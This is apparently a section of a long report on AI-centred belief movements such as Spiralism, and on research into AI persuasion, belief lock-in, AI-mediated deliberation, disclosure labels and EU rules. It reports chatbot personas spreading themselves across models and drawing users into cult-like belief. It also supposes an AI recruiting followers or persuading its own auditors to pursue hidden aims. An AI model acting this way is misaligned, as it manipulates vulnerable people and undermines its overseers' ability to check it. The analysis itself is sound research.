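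### When the founder is gone

The sociologist Max Weber used the word charisma for authority that rests on a leader's extraordinary personal qualities. He argued that this authority has to pass into something more ordinary, such as an office, a family line or a set of rules, if the movement is to continue. Movements often split at this point. After a mob killed Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, in 1844, most of his followers accepted Brigham Young as their leader, but others formed rival churches. Moon's widow and some of his sons led competing groups after his death in 2012. A split can help a movement spread, since several branches may reach more people than one. A movement with no central leader also avoids fights over who will succeed that leader.

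Spiralists came closest to solving this problem when they used spores to move their personas from GPT-4o to other companies' models. Many of the accounts Lopez recorded were still active in 2026, whereas Crustafarianism faded on Moltbook soon after its main author slowed down. These movements are at most about two years old, so none has had to pass its beliefs on to members' children.

### What changes when the teacher is a machine

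**It is always there.** Miss Lee had several verbal converts in one small community for many months, but none became fully committed until after she moved into a member's home, a few dozen yards from the others. Constant contact helped them interpret even minor daily events through the doctrine, and a believer was nearby when someone wavered. A chatbot can offer much of this to millions of people at once, at any hour, but most chatbots wait for the user to write first. A friend notices when somebody stops coming, and people often conform to keep such friends. Someone who drifts away from a chatbot may lose only the chatbot, though the grief over GPT-4o shows that this can be painful.

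**It can fit the doctrine to each follower.** Arguments that addressed a person's own reasons worked well in the debunking experiments, and a chatbot could adapt a religion in the same way. But followers may then share fewer beliefs. Suppose a doctrine has ten tenets and each person's chatbot independently drops or rewrites one in five to suit its user. Each follower still holds eight of the original tenets on average, but a group of five friends has only about three in common (10 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 3.3). Human preachers adapt their message too, but a fixed scripture and other members' corrections limit how far it drifts.

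Real chatbots would not vary independently, because many people use the same model. In Spiralism, users' revelations were so similar that some were angry to find their private ones on strangers' accounts. A vague doctrine also survives rewriting better than a precise one. Followers who all revere the Spiral can feel united without agreeing on what it is, at least until they have to make a decision together.

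**A machine has authority but makes no visible sacrifice.** Users may trust an assistant because it has been right about their tax forms and medical questions, a record that a new prophet lacks. That trust may be enough for people to accept what a chatbot tells them, and the persuasion experiments suggest that it often is. It may not be enough for them to give up a job for a belief. On Henrich's account, they would want to see somebody else do it, so a machine would have to rely on human followers to make such sacrifices.

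**Its owner can alter or withdraw it.** Even a government that imprisons a human prophet can't change his personality overnight, as a company can with its model. OpenAI removed the model behind most Spiralist cases, and a company could also change its model's answers about consciousness without telling anyone. Followers can protect themselves from the owner by using a downloadable model, which they can keep indefinitely. But every copy of a model can go on producing new revelations, unlike a dead founder, and a follower who dislikes one answer can ask again. The movement would need some way to decide which answers counted, and in practice people would probably have to make that decision.

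### Three ways it could happen

A human leader could use AI for the parts that take the most time. The leader would settle the doctrine and make the visible sacrifices, while chatbots answered questions and kept followers company. Miss Lee gained only five fully committed converts in her first two years in America, and answering doubts took up much of her effort. This route needs the fewest new abilities, since each part already exists separately. Andy Ayrey came closest when he selected and wrote up Truth Terminal's gospel and trained a model on it, but his religion was a joke and there is no sign that he asked anyone to live by it. A serious leader's followers might also grow more attached to the chatbot than to the leader, or notice when the two disagreed.

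Spiralism arose differently, without anyone planning it. A model's habits, a company's update and many users' hopes were enough to produce thousands of cases. Such a movement can appear quickly and has no leader to discredit, but it also has no one to set a common doctrine, ask for commitment or prepare for the loss of the model. Human organizers could do these things later, and an ambitious follower who took over a scattered movement would make it a human-led one.

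An AI could also build a movement to pursue its own aim, but none of the cases so far shows this. Lopez's parasite comparison doesn't require intention, the two Claude models that drifted into spiritual talk recruited nobody, and people were involved in both Truth Terminal and the Church of Molt. Better evidence would be a model that kept trying to recruit uninterested users in many separate settings, without instructions to do so or hints from users that they wanted it.

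Such an AI would face the same obstacles as any founder, and would need people to make its sacrifices credible. But it might not need a lasting movement. If it wanted somebody to sign a document or open an account, a few people who cooperated for a week would be enough, and the petition experiments suggest that persuading people to act once is much easier than changing their worldview. The requirements for a lasting belief system are therefore a poor measure of how much harm a persuasive AI could do in the short term.

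### The cases compared

The table uses the early Unification Church as a human comparison. "Shown" means there is direct evidence of the condition in that case, and "partly shown" means the evidence is incomplete or the condition was only partly present. A condition marked "not shown" may have been present without anyone recording it. The marks for doctrine concern the teachings themselves, while the others concern human followers.

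| Requirement | Unification Church | Spiralism | Truth Terminal | Crustafarianism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent doctrine | Shown | Partly shown: linked ideas, vague terms | Partly shown: a mock gospel | Shown, though a person may have shaped it |
| Memorable ideas | Partly shown: nobody tested recall | Partly shown: the same symbols recur | Partly shown: a famous image that people made | Partly shown: a striking lobster theme |
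| Recruitment through personal ties | Shown | Partly shown: forums, but many separate cases | Not shown | Not shown |
| Costly commitment | Shown: wages and communal living | Partly shown: unpaid work that no group required | Not shown: buyers could hope for profit | Not shown: buyers could hope for profit |
| People whose actions prove belief | Shown | Partly shown: by users, not by the chatbot | Not shown | Not shown |
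| Surviving a failed prediction | Shown: active long after 1967 | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Succession | Partly shown: continued after Moon's death, but split | Partly shown: some personas moved to new models | Not shown | Not shown |

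## Manipulation, shared knowledge and the safeguards tried

A persuasive AI could give someone a lot of influence without creating a lasting movement. Who benefits most depends on which part of persuasion still takes a lot of money or effort once arguments take almost none to produce.

### Who gains when persuasion is cheap

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that contests now decided by motivation, reasoning and rhetorical skill could come to depend on access to the most powerful AI. A well-funded lobbying firm with the best model might then beat a rival with a stronger case. Studying the AI did little to help the elite debaters catch up, since this coaching added only about 1.6 fact-checkable claims per conversation.

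This is a stronger reason to have some AI than to have the most expensive one, because in the tests on 19 models, greater scale added only a little persuasiveness. With a reward model, a small downloadable model was as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o.

Small campaigners might therefore gain more, because a tenants' group that can't pay canvassers can still run a chatbot. Scammers and propagandists would benefit in the same way, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that a shortage of human workers has historically limited them. Nobody has measured how much small campaigners gain, and labour is only one of their costs. If a campaign has to spend $5 on advertising for each person who starts a conversation, $50,000 buys 10,000 conversations, far more than it could have staffed before, but a rival with $5 million gets a million. AI removes the staffing problem for both, and the rival still reaches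 100 times as many people.

The companies that run popular assistants have the strongest position of the three. They don't have to buy attention, they can change what an assistant argues for every user at once, and they decide what other people can do with their models. But there is little evidence that they could easily turn this position into political influence. Kalla's covert chatbot barely changed anyone's views. A constant slant might add up over many years, as in the averaging model with a fixed source, but only if people kept trusting the assistant.

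Hackenburg and colleagues also raise the possibility that an AI with its own aims could persuade the people who audit it. The number of people it could reach would hardly matter, because there are few auditors.

### The lock-in hypothesis

Heavy reliance on a few models could narrow a society's beliefs even if no company wanted it to. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which models learn beliefs from people, repeat those beliefs to them, and then learn from the people they have influenced. The paper uses "lock-in" to mean a state in which one set of beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade.

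In this loop, people count the same evidence twice. Suppose many people tell an assistant that a certain diet works, and its developer trains the next version on their conversations. When the new version tells them that the diet works, they take this as a second opinion, although it partly repeats their own. They become more confident, and the next version learns from that.

In the mathematical version, one AI and *n* users try to estimate an unknown number. Users keep taking their own measurements and combine them with the AI's latest estimate, which in turn draws on theirs. The AI gives each user's report a weight *a*, and each user gives the AI's report a weight *b*, where 1 means trusting it as much as their own. Each time confidence travels from the AI to the users and back, it is multiplied by:

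echo = *n* × *a* × *b*

If the echo is below 1, the circulating confidence shrinks with each trip, and everyone eventually finds the right number. If the echo is above 1, the confidence grows until it outweighs new measurements, and the group becomes certain of a wrong number. With 100 users and both weights at 0.09, the echo is 0.81, and only about 1.5% of the original confidence is still circulating after 20 trips. With both weights at 0.11, the echo is 1.21, and the confidence grows about 45-fold over the same 20 trips.

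Lock-in therefore seems to require very little trust, but this assumes that the AI gives each user's report the same weight however many users there are. If it averages the reports instead, *a* is 1 ÷ *n* and the echo is *b*, so lock-in would occur only if users trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. Their proof also counts any error, however small, as a false belief. A group whose early errors mostly cancel out could therefore lock in an answer very close to the truth, while an error that everyone shared would do more damage.

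People may keep trusting an assistant that repeatedly misleads them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed tricky questions about physics, probability and logic with an AI. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently accurate assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the wrong assistant still persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the accurate one. Political and religious questions rarely have an agreed answer to check against, so users may have even less to correct them.

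### Testing for lock-in

Qiu and colleagues first simulated the loop with 100 AI agents that repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had read all their opinions. On each of four political and social questions, the agents started with varied views and ended up close to one extreme. But the agents and the authority all ran on the same small model, and the agents received no new evidence. Groups that include people may behave differently. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites a story-rewriting experiment in which AI-only groups lost diversity, while groups of people and AI balanced creativity and diversity better.

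The second test used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 real conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured how varied they were, focusing on the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion. They expected variety to fall over time, and to start falling faster when a new version of a model replaced an old one.

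The results were mixed. Among these moral, political and religious concepts, variety fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo. The second prediction had stronger support, because the main measure's trend turned downwards at all three version changes the researchers could examine. They then followed the most active 1% of users to check that the change didn't simply come from different people using the site. All six measures pointed downwards, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was not.

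Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred, and something else could have changed at the same time as the models. A new version might be better at certain tasks and attract more questions about them. Users' messages show what they chose to discuss, which can become narrower while their beliefs stay the same, so a change of topics doesn't show that a society can no longer correct a false belief.

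Researchers have better evidence for separate parts of the loop than for the whole. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) cites studies showing that models produce less varied text than people do, that post-training is the most consistently identified cause, and that users' own work becomes more alike. Evidence is missing for the step in which people's narrower output becomes training data and narrows the next model. According to *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026), nobody had studied the complete loop.

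### The Habermas Machine

An AI can also help people find views they already share, so agreement isn't always a sign that something has gone wrong. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts statements for groups who disagree. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people reach mutual understanding through discussion.

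In a typical session, up to five people answered a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system then worked like this:

1. Each person writes a short opinion with reasons.
2. One language model drafts a set of possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. The system holds a simulated election with these predicted rankings and shows the group the winners.
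5. People rank the winning drafts and criticize the one that comes out on top.
6. The system writes revised statements, and the group votes again.

The experiments' 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, according to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, and disagreement fell in groups that used the AI but not in discussions without a mediator. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the UK population produced similar results. The preference for the AI's statements was modest, but the AI produced them in seconds, while human mediators took several minutes.

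Even an accurate simulated election requires a choice about what counts as fair. Suppose three people would rate statement A at 6, 6 and 0 out of 10, and statement B at 5, 5 and 5. A wins a majority vote, but B has the higher average. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain that the system uses rankings partly because people could exaggerate their ratings to get their way. They report that the system's first statements gave minority views about their fair share of weight, and its revised statements gave them more. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) looks for voting rules that would guarantee minorities some influence and let them avoid the statements they most dislike.

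### Objections to machine-made consensus

The participants never talked to one another. In *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM), Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that this hardly counts as deliberation, because people build trust and empathy by working through their disagreements in person. The experiments didn't measure whether participants came to respect their opponents more, so the machine may have produced wording that everyone could accept without reducing the conflict. Tessler and colleagues reply that people may be more honest when nobody else can judge them, but accept that it is unclear whether a policy can last without trust between the people who agreed to it.

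Some philosophers object to making consensus the goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Alessandro Volpe points out that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organized around reaching consensus. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), Palomo Hernández argues that the machine gives people a secondary role in their own deliberation. People could also be less willing to question the wording of a system they regard as neutral, and whoever trains it influences which compromises they see.

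These objections are much stronger against using the statements to make decisions than against using them to start a discussion. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, say that such statements should work like a compass, helping a public see where it might go without committing it to a route. Caution would matter more with larger groups, because a statement that thousands of people can endorse may have almost no content and would be hard to check against thousands of opinions.

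AI can also prepare people to talk to each other. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,173 Americans to discuss a policy in groups of three in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*. Some first spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason, without arguing for either side. Their discussions scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher for quality than those of people who had watched an unrelated video or reflected in writing, and they reported more empathy towards people who disagreed. The same AI model ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so the scores might have been biased towards habits the chatbot had encouraged, although the researchers checked a sample by hand.

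### AI labels

Telling people they are talking to an AI is the most common safeguard, but it does almost nothing to reduce persuasion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested three versions of the same conversation on 1,500 British adults in July 2026. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent AI label. When the label also revealed the chatbot's persuasive purpose and instructions, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

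The simple label probably failed because it told people something they already knew. In every group, labeled or not, at least 98% of participants recognized that their partner was an AI. A label also had no significant persuasive effect on written messages in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), where 1,601 Americans read arguments about public policy.

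A label identifying AI-written posts might matter more on a forum like r/changemyview, where the Zurich accounts posed as people with particular life histories. Such a label would have done little about Spiralism, whose followers knew they were talking to an AI and valued it for being one.

Disclosing the purpose worked better but still left half the effect. It also depends on the operator telling the truth, and people may stop noticing the warning after seeing it many times. Disclosure would also hurt honest campaigns, because participants who saw the full disclosure judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it.

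### What the EU prohibits

The EU has made the weaker kind of disclosure compulsory. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to identify themselves as automated, and companies that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The rule doesn't require companies to disclose what their chatbots are trying to make people believe.

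The AI Act's ban on manipulation goes further. Article 5 bans AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they substantially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live* calls this a ban on "cognitive behavioral manipulation", which sounds broader than the legal test. A separate clause covers AI that exploits people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

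A chatbot that tricked lonely people into giving away their savings could easily meet this test. One that shifted opinions on a tax by ten points probably wouldn't, because a changed opinion isn't a harmful decision or evidence of manipulation. Spiralism would be a hard case because some followers came to serious harm, but there is no evidence that anyone designed GPT-4o to recruit them.

According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026), the European Commission's AI Office enforces the ban for assistants such as ChatGPT that run on their provider's own model, and for AI built into the largest platforms. National authorities enforce it for most other systems, which would include a small religious group's chatbot running on another company's model.

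Providers of the most advanced models must also address "harmful manipulation" as a large-scale risk. Many of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have signed a voluntary code that helps them show they comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose models, but Meta has not (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

Early enforcement has concentrated on subjects other than manipulation. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says they covered safety, security, outside evaluations, monitoring, copyright and training data. Safety questions could include manipulation, but the article doesn't mention it. The newest ban, which took effect on 2 December, covers AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual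 images of people without their consent. The fine for breaking it can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The ban on manipulation carries the same maximum fine.

### What the companies promise

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the severe risks, such as cyberattacks, that it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. It said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, including restricting political campaigning and lobbying and investigating misuse. Google DeepMind took the opposite approach in September, adding a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse the model to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing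 severe harm on a large scale.

OpenAI's approach makes sense if persuasion harms people gradually and through particular uses, because the company can then respond as cases appear. But a restriction on campaigning doesn't cover a persona that asks its user to start a movement. A threshold like DeepMind's could catch a dangerous model before release, but that depends on the test chosen. For example, a test based on a ten-minute conversation about taxes wouldn't measure how much the model could harm a lonely person over six months.

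Each company can change its own policy at any time, so the 2025 versions may not reflect how either handles persuasion in late 2026. The EU's requirement is harder to drop, and it obliges OpenAI to address harmful manipulation by its most advanced models in Europe whether or not OpenAI tracks persuasion under its own framework.

### Freedom of belief

Rules against manipulation are much harder to justify when the person being influenced calls the result their religion. An essay in The Conversation, written before Spiralism appeared, predicted that people would soon worship AI and argued that governments should let them. It supports regulating abuses, since chatbots might tell followers to do something dangerous and designers might exploit followers for data. But it opposes suppressing AI religions or making companies restrict their chatbots to prevent them. It argues that most believers would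 probably be peaceful and that there is no basis for treating their faith differently from older ones.

There is a strong case for tolerating the believers. Many established religions also make claims that nobody can test, and people join them through friendship and emotional need, as Moon's early followers did. A government that banned AI worship because its doctrine was false would have to explain why it allowed other religions. Requiring GPT-4o to be accurate sharply reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories, but this safeguard would help little with beliefs such as the sacredness of the Spiral, which can't be fact-checked.

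The strongest reply is that freedom of belief belongs to the followers, while the chatbot is a company's product. A rule that stops companies from building assistants that claim to be suffering or urge users to recruit their friends doesn't forbid anyone to believe, meet or worship. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights also protects people from coercion that would impair their freedom to choose a religion. Manipulation isn't always coercion, but it can undermine the same freedom. On this view, protecting religious freedom may sometimes require restricting the chatbot, which the essay opposes.

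The essay also expects AI religions to be less hierarchical, because every follower can speak to the deity directly. But the model's owner would still rank above every follower, and followers could not tell whether a new revelation came from a business decision. A priest can also mislead a congregation, though its members can at least see who is speaking and ask what he gains.

This reply justifies some restrictions more easily than others. Regulators could require a company to disclose hidden instructions, forbid it to use a chatbot's spiritual authority to obtain money or data, and make it stop the chatbot from encouraging violence or telling a person in a manic episode that they have been chosen. None of these rules requires an official to judge a doctrine, but a ban on all talk of machine consciousness would, because whether an AI could be conscious is an open question as well as an article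 of faith. Such a ban would also have no effect on followers who run a downloaded model.
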